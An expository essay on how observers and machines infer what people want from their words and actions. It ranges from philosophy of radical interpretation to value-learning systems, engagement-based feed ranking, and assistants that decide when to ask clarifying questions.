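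In *Normative assumptions*, a later post, Armstrong asks why we should stop at regret when we could just ask people what they value. He answers that people lie, mislead and have biases, and that labelling their false statements would not solve the problem. Researchers could collect thousands of statements, label the false ones, and use the labels to learn which statements to discount, but each label is also a person's statement. Speakers who label their own statements can mislead twice, and other people would bring in their own biases. If Alice were willing to lie about playing to win, she would also be willing to say that she meant it, so her friend would learn very little by asking "Are you serious?"

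Checking is still worthwhile, because a witness with nothing to gain from a lie is less likely to repeat it, and two witnesses who have never met are unlikely to make up the same story. But these checks have to end with somebody whose word the observer accepts without checking.

Armstrong's partial remedy is to decide beforehand which emotions and which of people's stories about themselves matter most, and to interpret their answers accordingly. He illustrates this with the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. If the number comes up at random in a quiet classroom, nearly everyone calls the change in price a bias. If the price changes because the seller insulted the buyer, people are less sure. If the seller also broadcasts the insult to the world, paying less seems perfectly rational. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, but observers' beliefs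 about whether the buyer had something at stake differ. Armstrong accepts that people's judgements about emotions are human answers too, and that different cultures would resolve the unclear cases differently.

### Words also need interpreting

Even a sincere statement is useful only to a listener who knows what the words mean. If Alice used "win" to mean losing and wanted to lose to Bob, she would honestly say that she was playing to win.

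The philosopher W. V. Quine made this problem famous in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist will write down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", and Quine argued that with enough adjustments to how other words are translated, either translation would fit everything the speakers do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the general conclusion that we can study what other people mean and believe only from the outside, and that no account is uniquely correct from that standpoint.

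Quine did not think that sharing a language solved this. In a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, he wrote that "the problem at home differs none from radical translation", except that at home we have to deliberately set aside our habit of taking a neighbour's words to mean what we would mean by them. We sometimes do this already, when following the habit would give too absurd a reading.

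Donald Davidson took the problem further in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). An observer can work out what Kurt's sentences mean from what he believes, or what he believes from what his sentences mean, but a newcomer knows neither. Davidson started from the idea that an observer can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without understanding it. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" mostly when it is raining near him, the observer can take the sentence to mean that it is raining.

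This works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. Davidson therefore held that an interpreter has to treat speakers as mostly consistent and mostly correct by the interpreter's own standards, a requirement philosophers call the principle of charity. He meant it to apply also to people who speak the interpreter's own language. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he thought that "all understanding of the speech of another involves radical interpretation".

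Charity serves the same purpose as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Which sentences Kurt accepts depends on both his beliefs and what he means by his words, just as Alice's call depends on both her planner and her reward function. In each case, the observer sees only the combined result and has to assume something about one part to find the other.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on inside his body, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis objected that Davidson's approach paid too much attention to beliefs that people put into words and too little to those they show in other ways. His preferred method first works out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does and senses, and then works out what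 his words mean. It treats speech as more behaviour to explain, so speech has no special standing as evidence of what people want.

Absurd accounts of Karl are ruled out by principles that Lewis thought everyone already accepts about people. One of them, which he called the Rationalization Principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This excludes an Alice who wants nothing and an Alice who always defeats her own purposes. It does not exclude the greedy pair, in which Alice wants only to do exactly what she does, since that desire gives her an excellent reason for everything she does. Lewis's version of charity excludes this last Alice, because it requires observers to attribute to her the kind of basic desires they would have had in her place.

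Lewis came to rely more openly on such limits. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, quotes him as saying that matching people's states to their behaviour and experience leaves the contents of those states open "very badly", so an interpreter also needs "principles of humanity" about what people can sensibly want. A basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also admits that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that an interpreter should consider Karl together with others of his kind. That helps with one habitual liar in an honest town but not with the negated pair, because an observer could apply the negation to everyone in the town at once.

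Lewis would probably not have worried about the negated Alice. He thought that the principles partly define what beliefs and desires are, so an account that breaks them badly is not a rival account of her desires. If someone proved that his principles allowed two perfect but different interpretations of Karl, he would conclude that he had left out a principle. Armstrong similarly says that normative assumptions are part of the definition of what a person wants. On both views, the observer interprets behaviour using principles that do not come from the behaviour itself.

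Looking inside Alice's head may not avoid the need for interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs that could have produced her call. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program would show whether she wanted money or Bob, but only if labels such as "card estimate" and "chance of winning" meant what they seem to mean. To read a brain in this way, someone would first have to find out what its states stand for. According to *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a later post showed that even an agent's complete algorithm does not determine what it wants or how rational it is.

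### Conventions that cooperation can test

The best reply to this is that people use words to do things together, and would soon notice if the words did not work. Lewis's example is a community that shouts "Ionlay!" when there is a lion nearby. Each speaker tries to shout it only when a lion is there, each listener believes it, and each expects the others to do the same. If some of them used it to mean that the coast was clear, the custom would not last long. Alice's friends would also discover a private meaning for "win", since they could ask her who won the last hand and look at who had the chips.

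Cooperation is therefore good evidence of what words mean when they describe things that several people can see. Up to a point, we can also use it to test statements about wants. For example, a woman says "I want the left box", her partner passes it to her, and she opens it, eats what is inside and stops asking. If people regularly refused what they had just asked for, requests would be useless. The infants who expected a listener to hand over the right object after hearing "koba" seem to have relied on the same connection between asking and wanting.

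The difficulty is that the negated woman also opens the box and stops asking. Suppose there are two boxes, she wants exactly one of them, and she has reached for the left one. She may act to get what she wants or do the reverse, and she may say what she wants or say the reverse.

| How she acts | How she speaks | What she must want | What she would say she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get what she wants | Sincerely | Left box | "The left box" |
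| To get what she wants | In reverse | Left box | "The right box" |
| In reverse | Sincerely | Right box | "The right box" |
| In reverse | In reverse | Right box | "The left box" |

When she says "the left box", the observer can discard the two middle rows. The first and last remain, and no number of further successful exchanges would distinguish them, because the two reversals cancel out every time, as they did for Anscombe's liar who was also mistaken. Her partner would already be assuming the first row by saying that the exchange succeeded because she got what she wanted. Her smile and thanks don't settle the matter either, because they are behaviour that fits both rows.

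Speech still helps. The observer could interpret her actions alone only by assuming that she acts to get what she wants, and her words alone only by assuming that she is sincere. He could not infer her honesty from the first assumption or her competence from the second. Once he knows that her words and actions match, either assumption gives him the other. Someone who grants only that people usually act to get what they want can then learn from experience that they usually tell the truth about it, without assuming sincerity separately. But cooperation has only connected the two assumptions, and neither follows from behaviour.

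### Similar minds and the person's own agreement

The philosopher Hopkins finds it puzzling that people's own accounts of their motives largely coincide with the accounts that others reach, although people give their own without considering evidence. Armstrong's explanation is that everyone has an "empathy module", a mental mechanism that takes in someone's behaviour and gives an estimate of what that person wants. He thinks that evolution has made these modules much alike. Let $h_K$ be what others have seen of a person K, and $\check h_K$ the history that K knows from the inside. For two observers, H and J,

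$$E_H(h_K) \approx E_J(h_K) \approx E_K(\check h_K),$$

where $E$ is each person's module. H and J agree with each other because their modules are similar, and K agrees with them because she uses a similar module on herself.

Armstrong puts forward two reasons someone might give for thinking that H's estimates of what K wants are right: K often confirms them, and they help to predict what K will do. The first reason relies on K's testimony. When H says "You wanted the money, didn't you?" and K says yes, her answer supports H only if she is sincere and knows what she wanted. On Armstrong's account, she found out what she wanted with the same kind of module that H used, so a mistake built into everyone's module would lead people to agree reliably on the wrong answer.

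Successful predictions don't settle the matter either, because the account that predicts people best need not be the best guide to satisfying them, as Armstrong notes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He also expects the modules to work well only in typical situations and to differ somewhat between people and cultures.

Talk might supply what a module would otherwise provide. A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* imagines giving aliens examples labelled "wants to take a walk", then others labelled "wants to braid their hair" or "wants to be accepted". After enough examples, the aliens would form a general concept of wanting, though they would be unsure about unusual cases. They might then agree with human observers without having inherited anything from human ancestors. A child whose father keeps explaining why her brother does things could be in a similar position,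 although she may also have a module.

### What would happen without speech

Shared assumptions and shared talk both lead people to agree, so everyday agreement cannot show how much each contributes. The two explanations make different predictions about people who have no speech to rely on. If agreement comes mostly from shared assumptions, these people should still largely agree with each other, and with speakers, about what someone is doing. If it comes mostly from talk, their judgements should vary whenever the behaviour fits several aims, and groups who grew up without a common language should interpret the same action differently.

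The evidence falls between these predictions. Infants, apes, viewers of silent films and homesigners could all judge some aims or feelings without speech, but the homesigners could not predict what someone with a false belief would do. These studies mostly measured whether observers were right, or what they expected, rather than how far they agreed with one another. A better test would show homesigners from different families the same ambiguous actions and compare their answers with each other's and with those of speakers. Even that would not remove all communication, since homesigners point and gesture to the people around them. Observers could also agree without speech because people learn to behave in ways that others can read.

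Davidson would have rejected the idea of a test without any communication. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* reports, he claimed that only creatures in communication with others can think, so a creature that had never communicated would have no thoughts about anyone's goals. The experiments with infants and apes are hard to reconcile with this claim if their looking reflects real expectations about goals. Davidson could reply that an animal can look longer at a surprising event without having a thought about it.

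People see only each other's behaviour, yet they largely agree about each other's aims, and the people they judge usually say they are right. This doesn't show that behaviour alone is enough to reveal what someone wants, because the observers' agreement may come from assumptions they all started with. Counting speech as behaviour doesn't change this, since observers also have to assume that speakers are sincere or that they act to get what they want.

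Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation, that observers share assumptions they did not learn from observation, still holds. But agreement between observers does not show that those assumptions include a detailed picture of human desires. The observers who began at 90% and 50% disagreed about what poker players usually want, and they ended up within five percentage points of each other because both believed what Alice said.

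## Machines that learn goals from words and actions together

A value learner is a machine that tries to find out what people want so as to act on it. To learn from speech, it needs a numerical version of the sincerity assumption. For each goal a person might have, it needs the probability that someone with that goal would say what she said. Statisticians call this a likelihood, and the learner multiplies it by the likelihood of what she did:

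$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{words}, \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{words} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}).$$

Suppose a robot is helping a woman cook and thinks she is equally likely to be making porridge with fruit, a fruit parfait or a vegetable stew. She says she wants something warm, then fetches strawberries. The robot's estimates, calculated from invented likelihoods, are as follows.

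| Dish | Chance she would say "something warm" | Chance she would fetch strawberries | Estimate from her words | Estimate from her action | Estimate from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porridge with fruit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 49% | 49% | 92% |
| Fruit parfait | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2% | 49% | 5% |
| Vegetable stew | 0.4 | 0.01 | 49% | 2% | 3% |

The woman's words fit porridge and stew equally well, and her action fits porridge and parfait equally well, but only porridge fits both. As with the friend who talked of giving up sugar, multiplying the probabilities is a mistake if the words are directly linked to the action, as they would be if she had said "I'll get the strawberries".

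### Literal and pragmatic listeners

The likelihood of a sentence depends on how people choose their words. A literal listener considers only whether the sentence is true under each possibility, while a pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker said this and not something else.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, illustrate the difference between literal and pragmatic listeners with the sentence "I ate some of the cookies", which is literally true even if the speaker ate them all. A literal listener who began by thinking "all" and "not all" equally likely would still think so after hearing this. A pragmatic listener reasons that if she had eaten them all, she would probably have said "all", which is more precise.

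To put numbers on this, suppose she chooses among true sentences in proportion to how well each would inform a literal listener. If she ate all the cookies, "all" would make the listener certain of the truth and "some" would leave the listener at one half, so she says "some" one time in three. If she left any, she always says "some". Therefore

$$P(\text{ate all} \mid \text{"some"}) = \frac{\tfrac13}{\tfrac13 + 1} = \frac14.$$

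This is the same reasoning as in the model of teaching, with sentences in place of paths. It can go wrong in the same way, because a woman who chats without choosing her words carefully may say "some" when she ate them all.

### Learning rewards from comments

Two years earlier, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, tested both kinds of listener on whatever people chose to say. In their game, which was like the one in *Show or Tell?*, a robot collected coloured shapes of unknown value. They first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each, with the teacher sending messages after every round. Teachers praised or criticised the learner in 63% of rounds, described the objects in 34%, and said where the learner should have gone in only 6%.

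A machine has to work out what each comment is about. "Good job" refers to the objects the learner has just collected, "Top left would have been better" to the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" to a colour. The researchers used a program that scores how positive a text is. Their learner looked for values of the colours and shapes that would explain the scores. It gave a comment a high likelihood if the comment's tone matched the value of the things it referred to.

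The literal learner did only this. The pragmatic learner also took a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and assigned a lower value to any feature the teacher had left out. This last rule suits teachers who, like many in *Show or Tell?*, are reluctant to mention worthless objects. A third learner was a small neural network trained on the recorded messages, paired with the true values.

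The researchers then had 148 new people teach the machines. The literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. The human learners had earned 44.3%, but unlike the machines, they had seen their score after each round. The network misread rarer phrasings, especially descriptions of what was bad.

Their 2022 study examined how the speaker's purpose affects what she says. Participants played guides advising tourists who were picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that spots are worth one point. An instruction helps only where that mushroom grows, while a description applies to any patch. The speaker in Sumers and colleagues' model therefore weighs the tourist's reward in the patch she can see against the average reward in patches she can't. If the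 tourist will visit $H$ patches in all, the value of saying $u$ is

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u).$$

The 99 participants included in the analysis behaved roughly as the model predicts, mostly giving instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to tourists visiting two or four. A listener can therefore learn from the type of sentence as well as its content. Someone who says "pick the spotted red one" may mean only that it is the best of the three mushrooms there, while someone who says that spots are good is probably stating a general rule.

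The model's speaker maximizes only the tourist's reward, so it would say that spots are worth two points when they are worth one if that led the tourist to choose better. Contrary to this prediction, participants regularly preferred the true description, even though the exaggeration would have earned the tourist more.

### Using actions to fill gaps in an instruction

Someone who says "Can you hold that door?" expects the listener to see which door she is walking towards. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant called CLIPS that interprets such requests. The main test was a puzzle in which a player wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors that open with keys of the same colour. The player makes some moves and then gives the assistant an instruction.

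CLIPS assumes that the player has a plan for both of them. For each gem, it works out possible plans and uses the exponential rule from Baker and colleagues' inverse planning to calculate how likely the player's moves are under each plan. To estimate how likely the player's sentence is, it picks out a few important steps of a plan and uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to calculate the probability that someone would put those steps in the player's words. Since the plan accounts for both the moves and the sentence, CLIPS can multiply the two likelihoods even if the player announces what she is about to do.

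The assistant has to leave its own behaviour out of this calculation. If it assumed the player had planned for it to stand still, it would conclude that she wanted a gem she could reach without help.

The researchers also tested CLIPS on simulated household chores, such as setting a table. The table shows the average probability CLIPS gave to the player's real goal.

| Evidence | Gem puzzles (30 problems) | Household chores (25 problems) |
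|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Random guessing among the four gems would score 0.25, and some puzzles had no single right answer. One hundred people who saw the same puzzles averaged 0.67, and CLIPS' estimates correlated closely with theirs (0.93). In one puzzle, the player asked for a red key but needed two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picked up both. In another, she asked CLIPS to unlock a red door when there were two, and it chose the one that led to both of the gems she might want.

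Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems so that words and actions revealed different amounts about the goal, so the sizes of these gaps partly reflect their choices. CLIPS started with a complete list of possible goals. Its pragmatic reasoning is limited because the speaker it imagines picks at random which steps to mention. It interprets "the red key" by inferring what plan could have led to the request, without accounting for whether a player who wanted a different red key would have described it more clearly.

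### A robot that helps in the kitchen

No one can list every goal a person might have, such as every dish they might want to cook. According to Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, earlier systems for such open-ended goals used either words or actions. GOOD, published by Rachel Ma and others in 2024, keeps a list of possible goals, written as sentences, and revises it. When the user says something, a language model plays the part of a user with each goal, and the system uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the goals that make the remark most likely. Zhi-Xuan and others had already developed a comparable method for actions alone.

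*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system that combines words and actions to infer a person's goal. In the paper's example, a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and boils some water. Boiling water could be the start of many dishes, but the remark makes pasta more likely, so the robot fetches some. When the person puts the pasta in the pot, that action narrows down what "a quick Italian dinner" meant. The exact dish is still uncertain, so the robot asks whether the person wants red or white sauce.

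After each step, a language model summarises what the person has said and done and produces a list of dishes with a score for how well each fits. The robot then scores each possible next action $a$:

$$S(a) = \sum_{g} w_g F_g(a) + \sum_{l} w_l F_l(a).$$

Here $F_g(a)$ is how strongly dish $g$ calls for the action $a$, $F_l(a)$ is how well the action fits a stated preference $l$, and the designers set the weights $w$. A preference for something healthy, for example, raises the score of cutting fruit above that of fetching chocolate chips. The robot looks a few steps ahead, finds the sequence of actions with the highest total score and takes the first action in it.

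CLIPS calculates separate likelihoods for words and actions and multiplies them. BALI's language model uses both at once to score the dishes, which makes it hard to tell how much weight each received.

The researchers tested the robot in simulation with 30 recipes that it did not know in advance. The simulated person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", then followed a recipe that fitted both. Over 967 tasks, the researchers counted how often the robot's first guess was right, how often the right answer was among its top three guesses, and how many unnecessary steps it took.

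| System | First guess right | Right dish in top three | Unnecessary steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, words only | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| GOOD, words only | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

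When no questions were asked, BALI's first guess was right only about one percentage point more often than those of the systems that used words alone. Its main advantages were that it kept the right dish among its top three guesses more often and took far fewer unnecessary steps. Some of this improvement may come from planning, since BALI looked ahead while both word-based systems chose one step at a time. The researchers did not test an otherwise identical version of BALI that ignored the person's words or actions, so the table cannot show how much each contributed.

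The large gain in first guesses came from asking about two questions per task on average. Ghose and colleagues report that, with questions, the robot's last wrong guess came within the first 6% to 7% of the task. If so, its first guess should have been right more than 90% of the time, but the table gives 75% to 79%. They may have calculated the two figures differently.

When the robot knew all 30 recipes, a system that used only actions and had stored many ways of cooking each dish made 2.1 mistakes per task. BALI made 0.12 with a similar store and without asking questions, so the person's words still helped.

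The simulated people never made a mistake, changed their minds or misdescribed what they wanted. The only trials with a physical robot involved three members of the research group who had not worked on the project. They announced each action aloud so that the robot did not have to recognise it, which means the robot received even the evidence from their actions as words.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that future work use a person's instruction to set the robot's starting estimates. The robot would then steer the task towards situations in which people with different goals would act differently.

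### What people click on and what they say they want

Outside the laboratory, people's words and actions often suggest different goals. Social media companies mostly learn from actions. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes. The ranking treated engagement as a sign that the user wanted to see a post, which is a normative assumption about how wants lead to behaviour.

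Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users let a browser extension collect the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each user followed. The users then saw both sets in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

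Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the other set. The algorithm's political posts also expressed more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its choices left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's ranking. For political posts, observing users and asking them therefore gave opposite answers about what they preferred.

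Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's roughly 20 posts by what the user had said and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side, and less hostile, mainly because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. The researchers describe this part as exploratory, and the algorithm had chosen about half of the posts they ranked. The study shows that users' answers differ from their clicks, but it can't show which better reflects what they want. A user who says she doesn't want to see angry posts may be weak-willed when she reads them, or may be giving the answer she thinks she should.

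A later study suggests that part of the problem is how the platform interprets certain actions. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people chose to follow tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a very slight match instead.

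People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched their values much less, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs, probably because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If users who dislike a kind of post reply to it as often as users who like it, a reply is not evidence that someone wants more of it. The researchers did not test whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

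### Where the speaker model comes from

A learner that uses words needs a speaker model, which describes what people with each goal would say. The two simpler learners in the 2020 game got theirs mostly from rules the researchers wrote, while the network learned from messages paired with the right answers. The mushroom study assumed that speakers try to increase the listener's reward, and estimated from the data how consistently they do so. CLIPS and GOOD take their likelihoods from language models, which have learned from text how people usually phrase things.

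All of these methods have to assume that speakers are sincere. In the examples that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their language model, every speaker asks for what the plan requires. If a player asked for the blue key to mislead the assistant, CLIPS would treat the request as evidence that her plan involved a blue key.

An honest speaker can mislead a learner that has the wrong model of the speaker. In the mushroom study, a listener that assumed every guide was advising on a single patch learned too little from general remarks, while one that assumed four patches risked reading too much into a remark about one. Both did worse than a listener that estimated the number of patches from what the guide said. That listener also did slightly better than one that knew the true number, scoring 0.94 points against 0.93, apparently because participants did not follow the theory exactly. When the listeners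 went on to learn from their own experience as well, the one that knew the true number did better.

More conversation does not correct a wrong model of the speaker, and can make the learner more confident in a mistake. Suppose a robot serves a guest the same dish at four dinners, and each time she says it is lovely. The robot starts with even odds that she likes it, and assumes that guests call a dish lovely 60% of the time if they like it and 20% of the time if they don't. After the fourth dinner, it is 99% sure that she likes the dish. But suppose she is anxious not to offend, and calls a dish lovely 60% of the time if she likes it and 80% of the time if she doesn't. A robot that knew this would put the probability that she likes it at only 24%.

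A robot that assumed candid and polite guests were equally common would arrive at 39%, which would at least reflect its uncertainty. This approach worked for the listener in the mushroom study, but it helps only if the guest's real habits are among those the robot considers. Watching whether she finishes her plate would also help, if polite guests don't finish food they dislike.

Language models may also give words too much weight, as the agent in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment did. A system like BALI, which leaves the weighing to a language model, could make the same mistake without its designers noticing.

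## Machines that decide when to ask

BALI guessed the right dish much more often when it could ask the cook questions. But every question interrupts her, and some aren't worth interrupting her for. Much of the research on when a machine should ask starts from the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to get the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is.

### One reward, known to one player

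*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. That reward depends on the person's reward function, which she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each function she might have and revises these probabilities as it sees what she does. If she likes coffee, the robot tries to get coffee for her, whereas a robot that simply adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself.

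Because the reward is shared, the robot has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach, and designers don't have to program either aim separately. To teach, the person can act differently than she would alone. In one of the researchers' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, she would make two paperclips when working alone, worth 1.04. A robot that took this for ordinary work would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that expects her to teach can tell that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

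Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to compute the best strategies for such games, without assuming that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger games they solved, the person taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. Milli and Dragan showed that a robot that does this makes mistakes when the person is just doing her work and not trying to teach. Asking a question removes some of the uncertainty about whether she is teaching, because a person who answers knows that she is informing the robot.

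### What an answer is worth

The value of information in a question is the improvement in a decision that one can expect from knowing the answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a standard formula for it. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $y$ something the assistant could do and $U(y)$ what that is worth to the person, then

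$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid a]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)].$$

The first term is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected result of the best action without it.

Suppose that a woman tells an office assistant, a computer program, to "clear the old reports". The assistant thinks it 70% likely that she means all reports from before this year, and 30% likely that she means outdated drafts, whatever their date. Deleting the right files is worth 10 to her, and deleting the wrong ones costs her 20. If the assistant acts on the likelier reading, it can expect

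$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1.$$

If it asks and she answers correctly, it will always delete the right files and get 10. Acting at once is worth 1, so the value of information is 10 − 1 = 9. Subtracting 1 for her effort in reading and answering the question makes asking worth 10 − 1 = 9 overall.

Now suppose that deleted files go to a recycle bin, and that she notices any mistake and can have it put right at a cost of 2. Acting at once is then worth

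$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (10 - 2) = 9.4,$$

while asking is still worth 9. The assistant should delete the files and let her correct it. It is exactly as uncertain about her meaning as before, so a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would make it ask in both cases. The calculation does depend on her noticing. If she overlooked one mistake in ten and lost 20 each time, acting at once would be worth 8.56, and the assistant should ask after all.

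Many systems instead choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty. It is measured in bits, and a question with two equally likely answers provides one bit. Asking the woman which reports she means would provide 0.88 bits. If the assistant also thought she was equally likely to want to save space or to avoid confusion, asking about that would provide a full bit. But if she wants the same files deleted either way, the answer would not help the assistant decide what to delete. Pranav M R and colleagues make the same point about a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. Someone could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

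### Estimating the value with a language model

No one can list every meaning a request might have, or the value of every possible response. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that uses a language model to estimate both during the conversation. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. REVOIR takes the following steps.

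1. It proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It turns these scores into probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against each meaning. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of answering now.
3. It proposes five questions. For each one, it imagines how a user with each meaning would reply, revises its probabilities and drafts a new answer. The expected score of the new answers, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
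4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now, and otherwise answers.

If the user can correct the answer, REVOIR adds the expected gain from a correction to the value of answering, as in the recycle-bin example. The user sets how many words she is willing to read or write without a penalty, and beyond that limit the penalty grows with the length of the message.

The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user and scoring the answers from 0 to 1. They compared it with an otherwise identical version that seeks information gain, a system that asks until its uncertainty falls below a set level, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which the model decides whether to ask. The table gives results for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The first two systems did not penalize the first 200 words of each assistant message or the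 first 100 of each user message.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.54 | 3.1 | 0.56 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

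The scores are close together, but the range was narrow, since even a model that had seen the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.62. The systems differed mainly in how much they troubled the user. When she could correct them, REVOIR asked fewer questions, while the other systems that asked questions asked even more, though fewer were needed. But with the smallest word allowance, the total of REVOIR's questions and the user's corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

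The differences were larger with GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model. When the first answer was final, REVOIR gave better answers than ordinary reasoning, and the two systems that aim to reduce uncertainty came close to it only by asking 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The researchers also ran ordinary reasoning at five levels of effort. The model asked fewer questions as the effort rose, and very few above the "low" setting. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether it has understood the question.

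One result went against REVOIR. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering at once, with some reasoning, than with any method that asked questions. Asked about the film, it named five actors from five versions, and the scoring did not penalise long answers. An assistant can answer every reading of a question about a film, but when the woman asks it to delete files, it cannot delete two sets and let her choose between them afterwards.

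In the second test, the assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. For new users, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of preferences, or 56.0% when given examples of other people's preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that asked at every step did no better than REVOIR without examples, despite asking eleven times as many questions, so the choice of questions evidently matters as well as the number. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the others could ask as they went.

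### Training an assistant to ask

REVOIR simulates conversations for every decision, which takes a lot of computation. Other researchers train a model beforehand to learn which questions tend to be useful. Pranav M R and colleagues began with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a language model write a vague request from what was left. Their assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward in training was the share of the missing details it recovered. With one question per missing detail, it recovered 78% after training, compared with 28% before. When it could not ask questions, training made no real difference (14% and 15%), so the improvement came from asking and not just from better guessing.

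This is one of the few studies in the field that tested real users. Seventy-six people described a photograph they could see, answered questions for as long as they liked, and received an image. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per image and finished in about 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. Their descriptions and images also moved closer to the original, although the gains were small on the similarity scale used. However, they read and wrote more words in total because the questions and answers were longer.

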